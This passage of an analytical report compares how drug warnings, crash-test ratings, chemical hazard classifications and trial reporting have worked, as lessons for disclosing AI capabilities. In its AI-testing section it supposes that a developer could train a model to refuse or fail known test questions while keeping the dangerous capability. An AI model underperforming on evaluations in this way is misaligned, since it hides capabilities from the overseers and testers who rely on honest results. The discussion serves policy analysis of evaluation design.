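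Stone and colleagues reject this and publish suicide rates relative to 2004.

| | 2003 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls 10–14 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 2.42 |
| Girls 15–19 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.54 |
| Boys 10–14 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.41 |
| Boys 15–19 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.07 |

They emphasize that suicides fell between 2004 and 2007, while prescribing was also falling. The size of the drop in suicides depends heavily on the starting year, because the rate among girls was unusually high in 2004. By 2007, the rate for the youngest girls was 46% below its 2004 level but only about 5% below its 2003 level. Still, no group had a higher rate in 2007 than in 2003.

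An estimate of thousands of extra deaths therefore depends on how far suicides would otherwise have fallen. The relative rate for boys aged 15 to 19 fell from 1.06 in 1999 to 0.92 in 2003. A straight line through those two points reaches about 0.68 by 2010. The actual figure that year was 0.95, which would count as a large excess even though the rate had hardly changed since 2003. Nobody can observe whether the decline would have continued for those seven years.

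The later rise is even harder to blame on the warning. Stone and colleagues report that prescribing to young people had returned to its 2004 level by 2011, and that prescriptions for ages 12 to 17 grew by 43% between 2016 and 2022. Yet girls' suicide rates rose sharply from about 2013. Khan and co-authors reply that label changes take time to work, but prescribing had already fallen by 2005, so this lag does not explain the delay.

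*Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the dispute. They found 34 studies, of which 11 met their standards for research design, and concluded that mental health care fell after the warnings while poisonings and suicides rose markedly. The review isn't fully independent of the 2014 study, since the two share three authors, including Soumerai and Lu. Combining studies that rely on similar projections also doesn't remove the weakness they share.

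The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely, but the only study in the review that measured monitoring found no increase. Stone and colleagues argue that the boxed warning is still needed because a doctor who sees a patient get worse might otherwise raise the dose, not realizing that the drug could be the cause. This benefit is plausible but would be hard to detect in prescription records. The evidence that young people received less treatment is strong, the evidence for more suicide attempts is weak, and the evidence for more deaths is weaker still.

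### Rosiglitazone and varenicline

In May 2007, a published analysis of clinical trials linked rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, to heart attacks. Dispensing in Canada fell substantially between May and October, before the official Canadian warning in November, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. It is unclear from the study whether the official warning added to the decline already under way. Other diabetes drugs were available, which helps explain why doctors reacted so quickly. The FDA restricted rosiglitazone in 2010 but lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after a review of a large trial did not confirm the higher risk of heart attack.

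Pfizer's varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, shows more clearly what a warning can cost a seller. The FDA warned about psychiatric side effects and later required a boxed warning. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* cites company reports that sales fell by about a third from 2008 to 2014. Use in Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people on low incomes, fell by 38%. The FDA removed the boxed warning in 2016, after a large trial found that the risk was lower than the agency had suspected. In the meantime, some people who would have quit with the drug's help presumably kept smoking.

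Not every warning reduces sales. Until January 2026, the labels of the weight-loss drugs Wegovy and Zepbound carried warnings about suicidal thoughts, though not boxed warnings. The FDA then asked the makers to remove them after finding no increased risk. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Wants Suicide Warning Removed From Weight-Loss Drugs* (2026) notes that demand had been surging. Patients who badly want a drug and see few good substitutes may accept a warning that would severely hurt sales of a less popular product.

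### Removing the warning from hormone therapy

In the 1990s more than a quarter of American women took estrogen, alone or with a second hormone, partly in the hope of preventing heart disease and dementia. OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025) describes a study of more than 26,000 women that instead linked two types of hormone pill to strokes, blood clots and breast cancer. Prescriptions fell sharply after the first results came out in 2002, even among younger women with menopausal symptoms. The FDA then put a boxed warning on all estrogen drugs.

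On November 10, 2025, the FDA announced that it would remove most of that warning. *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapy for menopause*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the agency would remove the statements about heart disease, breast cancer and probable dementia but keep a warning about cancer of the womb lining on estrogen-only products. The FDA has since approved new labels for a first group of six products, and 29 companies have submitted changes.

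The main argument for removing the old warning is that it treated different women and different products alike. The FDA says that in randomized studies, women who start treatment within ten years of menopause have fewer fractures and lower overall mortality. JoAnn Manson of Harvard, who helped lead the original research, told OPB that without the boxed warning, people might look more closely at how the findings differ by age and health. The warning also covered low-dose vaginal creams, although the study had tested pills.

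The FDA adds that only about 2 million women aged 46 to 65 received a prescription in 2020, when there were about 41 million women aged 45 to 64. This is weaker evidence, because many of the 41 million had no symptoms that needed treatment, and because prescriptions began to collapse with the 2002 results, before the boxed warning existed.

The risks also remain for some women. The American Society of Clinical Oncology, quoted by Consultant360, responded that women who have had breast cancer should still not take hormones that circulate through the body. Perrone (2025) reports in *The FDA removes long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* that some doctors thought the process behind the decision was flawed. The FDA had relied on a panel of experts it convened in July, and a panel's conclusions can depend on who sits on it. A narrower boxed warning that distinguished between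 products and age groups would have addressed much of the criticism of the old one while keeping the risks prominent.

### What disclosure costs the seller

Varenicline and rosiglitazone show that a safety finding can be very expensive for the seller, who may never fully recover even if later evidence is reassuring. Much of the loss can come before any official warning. A company therefore has a reason to hide a bad result beyond getting a less alarming label, since hiding it may also prevent or delay news coverage.

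A company probably loses more sales when its product is the only one of several similar products to carry a warning. The boxed warning on antidepressants covers the whole class, so a doctor could not avoid it by switching brands. It even covers bupropion, although Khan and co-authors note that the FDA found no suicidal events in that drug's pediatric trials. A class-wide warning protects an honest company from losing sales to a rival that discloses less, but it also gives each company less reason to test whether its own drug is safer. An AI developer that is the only one to report a dangerous capability has no such protection.

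### When a warning is broader than the hazard

Suppose 500 people take a drug that does 5 points of net harm to each of 100 people and 5 points of net good to each of the other 400. Suppose also that a warning leads 30% of the first group and 15% of the second to stop taking it. The warning prevents 30 × 5 = 150 points of harm but also causes the loss of 60 × 5 = 300 points of benefit. Although the warning is accurate about the first group, it does more harm than good because the second group is four times as large.

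The result would change if the harm were more than twice as severe, or if the people who stopped were those who benefited least. Stone and colleagues think the second is likely with antidepressants. They estimate that about 85% of trial participants on the drugs improved no more than they would have on placebo, so many people who went without treatment may have lost little.

Precise wording helps only if people act on it, and the pioglitazone advisories suggest that they often don't. Warnings may work better when they spell out what prescribers should do. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing*, a study of dementia patients in Scotland, found much stronger evidence that prescribing fell after a 2004 warning than after a differently designed one in 2009. It links this difference to earlier findings that warnings with such instructions have more effect.

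A company's security department, when it chooses AI models for other staff, is in much the same position as a doctor. It may be blamed if a model it approved causes harm, but probably not for the work that employees could have done with a model it rejected. If it bans a model from the accounts department because of a "High" biology rating, the developer loses a customer and the risk from biological weapons is no lower. Developers would make this mistake less likely by stating in the system card which uses a rating concerns and what customers should do about it.

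## How car buyers and carmakers respond to crash ratings

Unlike doctors choosing drugs for patients, most car buyers face the risks of their own choice, and crash ratings give them safety information that is easy to use. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor in each of its tests. Cars that do well enough across the tests earn its Top Safety Pick award. Awards appear to raise sales, though how much is unclear. Their effect on car design is easier to see, and carmakers have sometimes improved only the parts of the car that IIHS tests.

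### Do the ratings predict deaths?

Ratings are useful only if cars that do well in crash tests also protect people on the road. Researchers check this by comparing death rates, but these also depend on a car's weight and who drives it.

Farmer's *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) examined IIHS's original frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. Cars rated good generally had fewer deaths per registered vehicle than cars rated poor, but those rated acceptable or marginal did not always fall in between. Farmer then compared the two drivers in head-on crashes between similar cars, controlling for factors that included vehicle weight and the drivers' age and gender, according to IIHS's *Test performance predicts outcomes in real world crashes*. Drivers of good cars were about 74% less likely to die than drivers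 of poor ones, with confidence limits of 28% and 91%. Across all two-vehicle crashes, the difference was 34% and was not statistically significant.

Teoh and Lund (2011), in *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes*, studied ratings from a test in which a barrier shaped like the front of an SUV hits the driver's side. They controlled for driver age, driver gender, vehicle type and vehicle weight. They included only cars with side airbags, so the airbags alone cannot explain the difference in death risk they found between ratings. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* used similar controls for ratings from a newer test, in which only 25% of the car's width hits the barrier.

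| Test | Crashes compared | Good | Acceptable | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frontal test (Farmer) | Head-on, similar cars | 74% | 45% | 45% |
| Original side test (Teoh and Lund) | Left side | 70% | 64% | 49% |
| Driver-side small overlap | All frontal | 12% | 11% | 5% (not statistically significant) |

The percentages are reductions in a driver's risk of death compared with cars rated poor. IIHS's *About our tests* describes a later analysis of 14 years of crashes, which put the head-on figure for cars rated good at 46%, well below Farmer's estimate. The small-overlap figure is probably low partly because it covers every kind of frontal crash, including many the test does not imitate.

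European ratings have also predicted real-world injuries fairly well. According to the literature review in *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers' Injury Severity*, Lie and Tingvall found that the ratings correlated with severe and fatal injuries but not minor ones. Strandroth and co-authors found that pedestrians suffered less severe injuries when hit by cars with better pedestrian ratings, so a test can also predict harm to people outside the car.

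All these comparisons could be misleading if careful drivers prefer highly rated cars. Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020), in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, tried to measure this effect using both the award, which buyers see, and the detailed crash measurements, which few buyers read. A car that barely wins an award should protect its driver about as well as one that barely misses it, so a sudden gap in death rates between them probably reflects who drives them. Liu and colleagues estimated that driving habits alone made drivers of award-winning cars about 22% less likely to die. A bias of that size would matter little for a 70% difference, but it could account for much of a 12% difference.

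Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, found a hint of the opposite in two-car crashes in Texas. Their simplest estimate was that an award cut the risk of a death in the car by about a tenth. When they used the individual test results to remove the influence of drivers' choices, the estimate rose to about a sixth, though the difference is within the margin of error. (Both fractions are calculated from their regression results. The paper's text gives a reduction of 160%, which is impossible and looks like a misplaced decimal point.) Even if the difference is real, both studies could be right, since Liu and colleagues counted deaths per car on the road while Duong and Scott counted deaths per crash.

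### Do good ratings sell cars?

Car buyers say they care about safety. In *Consumer survey about vehicle choice*, McCartt and Wells (2010) interviewed 928 American drivers, and 86% called safety a very important consideration. More than three-quarters had seen safety ratings or information about them.

Evidence from sales is more mixed. IIHS surveyed 206 Volvo dealers after the first small-overlap results in 2012, then 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealers after the results for small SUVs in 2013. In IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013), Volvo dealers reported selling 41% more of the well-rated S60 in the week after the announcement than in the week before. Subaru dealers reported 14% more sales of the Forester, which also rated well. *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* adds that sales of the Jeep Patriot, which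 was rated poor, did not change. These surveys cannot separate the effect of the ratings from that of advertising, discounts or ordinary weekly variation, and a one-week rise may only reflect people buying sooner than they otherwise would have.

Researchers who tracked carmakers' market shares and share prices after NBC's *Dateline* broadcast IIHS crash tests found no effect on either. Injury claims within a class of car closely followed the ratings, so the tests were informative, but buyers and investors apparently took little notice.

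The main difficulty for any sales study is that safer cars may also be better built or better looking. Duong and Scott get around this by using changes in the rules for the Top Safety Pick award. In 2015, for example, an acceptable rating in the driver-side small-overlap test was enough for an award, but in 2016 IIHS required a good one. A car could therefore lose its award without getting any worse. Their main model has the form

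log(sales) = β × award + effects of each test result + effects of the model + effects of city, brand and year + error,

where the award counts as 1 if the car has it and 0 if not. Because the model already accounts for the test results, β measures the effect of the award itself. Using registrations of new cars in Texas from 2014 to 2019, Duong and Scott estimated that an award raised sales by about 11%. Their standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 25%. When they applied the award rules of earlier years to the same cars, they found no significant effect, as one would expect if buyers were responding to the current award.

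The 11% includes the effect of advertising, because carmakers and dealers promote the award. It excludes any effect of test results that buyers look up themselves, but Liu and colleagues found that buyers focus on the award rather than the separate ratings behind it. Duong and Scott also compared cars just above and just below the government's cutoff for five stars. They got a similar estimate of 12% to 14%, but it was not statistically significant.

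There is less evidence about prices. Carmakers publish list prices before IIHS announces its awards, and controlling for list price barely changed Duong and Scott's estimate. Dealers could still offer smaller discounts on award winners, but list prices would not show this.

### The untested side of the car

The small-overlap test imitates a crash in which the front corner of a car hits a tree, a pole or another vehicle, missing the main energy-absorbing structures at the front. When IIHS introduced the test in August 2012, nearly every new car did well in the existing frontal tests. Of the first 11 cars tested, all luxury or near-luxury models, two were rated good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor (Claims Journal, 2012). The Volvo S60 was one of the two rated good. According to Work Truck, Volvo had run similar tests since the late 1980s, before any public rating gave it a reason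 to.

Other carmakers then caught up quickly. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these earned a good rating afterwards. But IIHS had tested only the driver's side. To see whether the changes also protected passengers, its researchers ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) describes the research in detail.

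| Small SUV | Driver's side | Passenger's side | Looked the same on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good | Yes |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable | Yes |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable | Yes |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable | Yes |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal | No |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal | Yes |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor | No |

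The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the passenger's door opened. Subaru dealers had sold more Foresters after the car earned a good driver-side rating, but it would have earned only a marginal rating for the passenger's side. Engineers could not have predicted these results by looking at the cars, because a carmaker can strengthen one side with a different material or a few extra millimeters of thickness.

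Some of the differences have innocent explanations. Results vary a little from one crash to the next, and the supports for the steering wheel and pedals can brace the driver's side. IIHS had also encouraged carmakers to improve the driver's side first if that let them fix more models quickly, because people often drive without a front passenger. Even so, more than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

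IIHS also ran the older test, with 40% overlap, on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well. This suggests that incentives mattered. Carmakers sell many of the same models in countries that drive on the left, where other organizations run that test on the side where American passengers sit. Nobody else ran the small-overlap test, so carmakers had no such reason to protect both sides in that kind of crash.

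IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. Liu and colleagues calculated that cars with a passenger-side rating that year averaged 2.3 on that side and 3.4 on the driver's, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (good). The gap varied by type of car. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reports that none of the midsize cars tested had a poor or marginal structure on the passenger's side, although some needed better head protection. Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings in a later round. Most cars now earn good ratings on the passenger's side.

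### What designing to the test costs

Rear seats had a similar problem. Carrier Management (2025) relays IIHS's finding that front seats had become much safer while rear seats had not kept pace. IIHS started frontal tests in 1995 but did not put a dummy in the back seat until 2022, so earlier frontal ratings did not measure protection in the seats where children usually sit. The Miami Herald reports that in a recent batch of 16 vehicles, the updated test still rated seven marginal and two poor.

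Carmakers also design to the cutoffs. Liu and colleagues looked at the four measurements from the side test that had left the most room for improvement in 2005. In two of them, many cars clustered just inside the limit for a better rating, probably because engineers made the cars just strong enough to earn that rating. A similar cluster in Gujarat was instead a sign of false reports, because independent measurements did not show it.

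A carmaker gets no credit for exceeding an award's requirements, and buyers cannot tell a car that barely met them from one that far exceeded them. Liu and colleagues simulated showing buyers a single continuous safety score instead. In the simulation, driver deaths fell by 7.4% as people switched to safer cars, or by 5.2% if carmakers adjusted their prices. The simulation kept car designs fixed, so it leaves out any change in carmakers' effort. AI developers' capability thresholds hide information in the same way when a developer publishes only whether a model crossed the threshold.

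The benefits of the tests still appear much larger than these costs. *Reducing informational asymmetry impacts choices and improves safety* (Sheehan-Connor, 2022) found that carmakers responded to IIHS tests by building safer cars and that people bought more of the highly rated ones. It estimates that the tests prevent 1,650 deaths a year. *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014), apparently an earlier version, found that cars redesigned before the tests began in 1995 showed no trend in death rates, while those redesigned afterwards became steadily safer. Carmakers knew the tests were coming and could time their redesigns, so the study used the year each model was normally due for a redesign. The 2014 version valued the improvement at more than $500 per vehicle and the 2022 version at $3,000 or more, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

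IIHS limits the damage from narrow designs by replacing tests once nearly every car passes. It dropped its roof-strength test in 2022 and has made its side test harder. The original side-test barrier weighed 3,300 pounds and moved at 31 miles per hour. The new one weighs 4,200 pounds and moves at 37, which gives it about 1.8 times the kinetic energy. Carmakers can keep up with changes like these. IIHS (2026) reports that 63 vehicles had qualified for awards by March 2026, up from 48 a year earlier, even though the rules were tougher.

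### Why buyers need not trust the carmaker

IIHS buys the cars it crashes from dealers, so a carmaker cannot supply a specially strengthened one. In the small-overlap test, the same share of each car's width hits the same kind of barrier at 40 miles per hour, with the same type of dummy in the driver's seat. Engineers measure how far the structure moved into the cabin and use sensors to measure the forces on the dummy. Greasepaint on the dummy's head and legs shows what they hit. IIHS publishes its procedures in *Test protocols and technical information*, so a carmaker that disputes a result can repeat the test.

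A fixed test procedure doesn't make all ratings comparable. A heavier car hits a fixed barrier with more energy, so frontal ratings are comparable only between cars of similar weight. Side ratings are comparable across all cars because a moving barrier hits each car with the same energy.

Leaving weight out of frontal ratings may also protect other people. Duong and Scott found that the risk of a death rose by about 31% when the other vehicle was 1,000 pounds heavier. They estimate that if ratings gave credit for weight, buyers would choose heavier cars, and the extra deaths would cost others about $213 million a year. That estimate is very uncertain, but the reasoning is sound. A rating that described the buyer's own risk more accurately could increase harm to other people.

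IIHS doesn't crash every model itself. It carries over a model's rating when the design has changed little, and since 2006 it has accepted some carmakers' own test data. Insurance Journal's *Institute's Revamp of Crash Tests Puts Manufacturers in Driver's Seat* (2006) describes the first check on that data, in which IIHS crashed a Buick Lucerne and confirmed the maker's result.

IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024) set conditions for using such data. The carmaker had to submit video, photographs, measurements of the cabin and the full sensor record. IIHS did not accept makers' data for its updated frontal test with the rear-seat dummy. A carmaker with no record at IIHS could submit only a passenger-side small-overlap test, and only after IIHS had run the driver-side test itself and rated the car good. Buyers therefore rely partly on the carmaker's data, but IIHS can check it against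 a car bought from any dealer. (Whether carmakers report safety defects honestly is a separate question.)

### What AI testing lacks

IIHS can buy a car and crash it without the carmaker's permission. An outside tester can buy access to many AI models just as easily, but that access comes with the developer's safeguards, which may block the requests that would reveal a dangerous capability. When they do, the tester can measure how well the safeguards work but needs the developer's cooperation to measure the underlying capability.

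AI testing also has no standard test equivalent to the crash barrier. Agreeing on one set of tests would make scores easier to compare, but it would also make designing to the test more dangerous. A carmaker that strengthens a car for a published test makes it safer in at least one kind of crash, but an AI developer that knows the questions could train a model to refuse or fail them without removing the capability. Testers would therefore have to give every model the same questions while keeping some of them secret. They would also have to replace questions more often than IIHS replaces its tests, because AI developers can release several models in a year, while carmakers redesign a model only about every five years.

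The record of real crashes is the hardest condition to reproduce for AI. Researchers could compare crash ratings with deaths because about 25,000 people die in vehicles on American roads each year, and the police record which cars they were in. There have been too few biological attacks to check whether OpenAI's threshold of 31% on virology questions is in the right place. Cyberattacks are common enough that such a check might be possible, but only if investigators could find out which model the attackers used.

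## How chemical, drug and car companies' own hazard reports held up when checked

Outsiders can crash-test a car, but for many other hazards most people see only the manufacturer's own report. Occasionally there is a second record to check it against, such as an official classification, a regulator's copy of the trial data or a video of the crash. These comparisons show that European chemical companies seldom contradict a binding official classification, but that most of the unfavorable antidepressant trials never appeared in medical journals. Honda failed to report more than half of its injury and death claims. Such gaps don't always mean that a company hid something, since companies also make mistakes and sometimes honestly disagree with a regulator.

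### Companies that classify the same chemical differently

In February 2012, ECHA opened its inventory of chemical classifications to the public, with more than three million records on over 90,000 substances (ECHA 2012). The agency had not checked the quality of the entries, but anyone could now see where companies had classified the same substance differently.

When the European Commission proposed revising the CLP regulation in 2022, it pointed to a large number of wrong, outdated and conflicting entries. In 2017, 59% of companies had multiple notified classifications for a single substance. By 2021 the agency saw an improvement, with only one self-classification for 78.4% of the 205,900 notified substances. That still left about 44,500 substances with more than one. (The first figure counts companies and the second counts substances, so they do not show how large the improvement was.)

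A substance that many companies sell is likely to have conflicting entries even if nearly all of them classify it correctly. If each of 25 companies independently had a 3% chance of entering the wrong class, the chance of at least one wrong entry would be

1 − 0.97^25 ≈ 53%.

Companies can also have good reasons to classify the same chemical differently. Kättström, Beronius and colleagues note in *Fulfilling the criteria for CLP classification* that companies do not all use the same data. Products sold under one chemical name can contain different impurities. ECHA reports that in one group of cases where inspectors found departures from an official classification, most of the companies said their product contained too little of the relevant impurity for that classification to apply. One company said it had submitted the wrong classification but had used the right one on its safety data sheet.

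Companies have a motive to prefer a milder hazard class for their chemicals, because a more severe one can bring legal duties and bans. Kättström and colleagues examined 20 EU laws that attach duties to a chemical's hazard class. The classes for cancer, genetic mutations and reproductive harm triggered duties in 19 of them, and seven laws banned some uses of substances in those classes or some kinds of exposure to them.

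### Which way the errors go

ECHA's *2014 CMR Report* (2015) compared companies' entries with the official classifications for these three hazards. Every supplier must use the official classification, so a milder entry breaks the law.

| Hazard | Entries checked | Milder than the official class | Milder after correction for form-filling errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 122,750 | 5.9% | 3.4% |
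| Genetic mutations | 54,130 | 8.8% | 3.0% |
| Reproductive harm | 90,543 | 9.9% | 3.7% |

For nickel diacetate, which can cause cancer, 1,005 of 1,136 entries lacked the right classification. All 1,005 still included the right hazard statements in the labeling section, so the companies had evidently filled in one part of the form and not the other. Counting these entries without checking the labeling section would have wrongly suggested that hundreds of companies were hiding a cancer hazard.

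ECHA did not analyze entries that were stricter than the official class, so its figures cannot show whether errors lean toward the milder side. FoBiG's *Impact of REACH on classification for human health hazards* (2014) summarizes a comparison that did include stricter entries, covering 142 chemicals made in very large quantities. FoBiG is a German toxicology consultancy that took part in the comparison. Companies' registration files classified 37 chemicals more strictly than the official classification did, and 29 of these files added a type of harm that the official classification did not cover. Another 20 chemicals had no official classification, and companies had classified 12 of them as hazardous. About a third of the added types of harm were identified through new experiments that REACH required, and the rest through reassessing old studies.

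The law partly explains this result. A company may add hazards to an official classification but may not weaken it, so a comparison with official classifications will tend to show companies being stricter. Hazards without an official decision would be a better test of companies' honesty. ECHA found several thousand substances that at least one company had classified as a cancer, mutation or reproductive hazard without an official classification requiring it. Either those companies were too cautious or others understated the hazard. Few of these disagreements will be resolved soon, because an official classification takes six to seven years and the EU adopted only 48 in 2020.

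Companies were also slow to follow new official decisions. For 11 of 13 recent official entries, there were significant mismatches with companies' classifications. This could reflect neglect as easily as resistance. Official classifications are also an imperfect standard, because countries often disagree. Across several countries' official lists, only 54% of classifications for cancer, 66% for mutations and 37% for reproductive harm matched.

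Errors are more common in mixtures, such as paints and cleaning products, where the seller has to work out the hazard from the ingredients. ECHA's *REF-6 Project Report* (2019) reports that 17% of the 3,391 mixtures inspected in 28 countries had the wrong classification. Each country chose which products to inspect, so this is not a rate for the whole market. A wrong classification can overstate the hazard as well as understate it.

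### The 1991 audit program

The US Toxic Substances Control Act requires chemical companies to tell the EPA immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a substance presents a substantial risk, even if the information does not prove it. By 1991 the EPA believed that some companies were not reporting worrying results, such as tumors in animals, after weighing them against other evidence themselves. Companies replied that penalties of up to $25,000 for each day a report was late discouraged them from searching their old files.

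The EPA then offered companies a one-time deal, set out in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991). A company that signed up would search its files and hand over any study it should have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million, and the EPA would not pursue it further over those studies.

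Ordinary penalties were much higher, and a company could in theory owe more than $90 million for a single study it had held back for ten years. The cap on the reduced penalties also meant that a company with more than 167 animal studies to report could submit the rest without paying more.

The first version of EPA's compliance audit program required companies to agree that each late study was a violation. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (1991) records that the agency dropped that condition and gave companies more time after industry objected. The agency also promised more guidance on what was reportable, because it did not want companies to respond with a "data dump".

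Companies submitted more than 10,000 studies. EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* puts the total number of substantial-risk submissions since 1977 at over 20,000, so this one program may account for about half. The lighter penalty for self-reporting evidently encouraged companies to report. But not every study necessarily revealed a hidden danger. A cautious lawyer would have advised a company to submit doubtful studies too, since paying $6,000 was much cheaper than defending a decision to withhold one.

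### Why the PFOA data surfaced later

DuPont took part in the audit program but did not hand over some of its most important data on PFOA, a chemical it used in making Teflon. In 1981 it had tested the blood of pregnant workers at its West Virginia plant. EPA alleged that PFOA had passed from at least one of the women to her fetus. DuPont also learned in the 1980s that tap water in nearby homes contained more PFOA than the company's own guideline of one part per billion allowed.

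EPA received the 1981 data only in March 2001, from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents in a lawsuit over drinking water. In 2004 Bilott also sent blood test results from 12 local residents, whose PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion. EPA (2013) gives the average for the general population as about 5 parts per billion.

The program had relied on each company to decide which of its files it had to report. DuPont argued that the 1981 data only confirmed what animal studies had already shown and did not establish a substantial risk. *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from the EPA. This could have been an honest disagreement, at least at first. That explanation is harder to accept for 1997, when the agency used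 its powers under a waste permit to ask DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA and DuPont replied without mentioning the human data.

By disclosing, a company whose factory had contaminated its neighbors' water could also face lawsuits and clean-up costs far larger than the fixed $15,000 penalty. There is no direct evidence that this influenced DuPont's decision, but an amnesty that covers only the fine doesn't remove a company's largest reasons to stay silent.

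The audit program made it harder to punish DuPont later. EPA had revised the program's terms several times, and DuPont claimed that the terms excused it from reporting environmental contamination. The judge found the documents unclear. EPA eventually agreed to seek penalties over the drinking water only for 1992 to 1996.

| How a court might have calculated the fine for the 1981 data | Largest possible fine |
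|---|---|
| The maximum for every day from 1981 to 2001 | $183.8 million |
| The daily maximum, but only for the last five years before the complaint | $16.6 million |
| The maximum for every month instead of every day | $6.1 million |

In December 2005 DuPont agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $10.25 million for eight alleged violations and $6.25 million for environmental projects. EPA (2005) called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under any federal environmental law, but it was less than 6% of the theoretical maximum for the 1981 data alone.

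Companies may submit reports that nobody uses. In a 2007 post on the public health blog The Pump Handle, a former participant in the reporting program and the DuPont case complained that no database existed for checking whether the EPA held a report on a given chemical, and blamed senior managers' lack of commitment.

### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

The FDA sees a drug's unfavorable trials as well as its favorable ones, but doctors usually learn about trials from journals. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files with the journal articles for 12 antidepressants. The FDA's files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

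| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published with the same conclusion | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA considered only 51% of all the trials, including the unpublished ones, positive. The drugs' average advantage over placebo was also larger in the journals, at 0.41 standard deviations compared with 0.31 in the FDA's data. Each of the 12 drugs still did better than placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all of its trials.

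Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the 22 missing trials or journals had rejected them. Journals' preference for positive results cannot fully explain why 11 trials were published with better results than the FDA had found. An article could make a trial's result look better by emphasizing a favorable measurement instead of the one the researchers had chosen in advance. Honest disagreement about which measurement was more informative may explain some of these changes, but probably not all of them, because so many went in the same direction.

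These figures concern benefits, and companies might report hazards more or less faithfully than benefits. One well-known case suggests that articles can leave out hazards too. In 2001 a journal article on a trial called Study 329 described the antidepressant paroxetine as effective and generally well tolerated in adolescents. New York State sued the maker, GlaxoSmithKline, in 2004 for withholding unfavorable data on children and teenagers, and the company agreed to publish summaries of its trials. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalyzed the original records and found that the drug worked no better than placebo and that suicidal behavior was more common among those taking it than the article had indicated.

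Publication of negative trials has improved since the 2008 study, in which journals reported only 3 of 36 as negative. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants and found that journals had reported 7 of 15 as negative. The other eight were still missing or misleading.

### Trials that never posted their results

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and generally to post results within a year of completion. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of them, and had posted results at some point for 63.8%. Compliance had not improved since mid-2018.

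Companies were more likely to comply than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. This suggests that many results are missing because of neglect or a lack of staff, since a university usually stands to lose less money than a drugmaker if a trial goes badly. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA had not imposed any when DeVito and colleagues wrote. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in 2021. In 2022, auditors at the US Department of Health and Human Services found that about half of 72 government-funded trials with results due in 2019 or 2020 had missed the deadline.

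The register makes these gaps visible because sponsors have to list a trial before they know its result. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm that withholds a bad result can pass for one that never ran a test. Registration prevents this, but some sponsors still do not report their results. A similar register for AI capability tests would at least let outsiders count the missing results.

### Honda's missing injury claims

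Since 2003 carmakers have had to send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regular reports of claims that a defect in their vehicles killed or injured someone. The agency uses the reports to spot defects early. In November 2014 Honda admitted that it had left out 1,729 such claims over 11 years. It had reported 1,144, so about 60% of the claims were missing.

The omissions came to light during the scandal over exploding airbags made by Takata, a Honda supplier. Consumer advocates accused Honda of leaving out claims, and an outside audit established the full number. Eight of the missing claims, including one over a death, involved Takata airbags, though Honda said it had told the agency about those eight in other ways.

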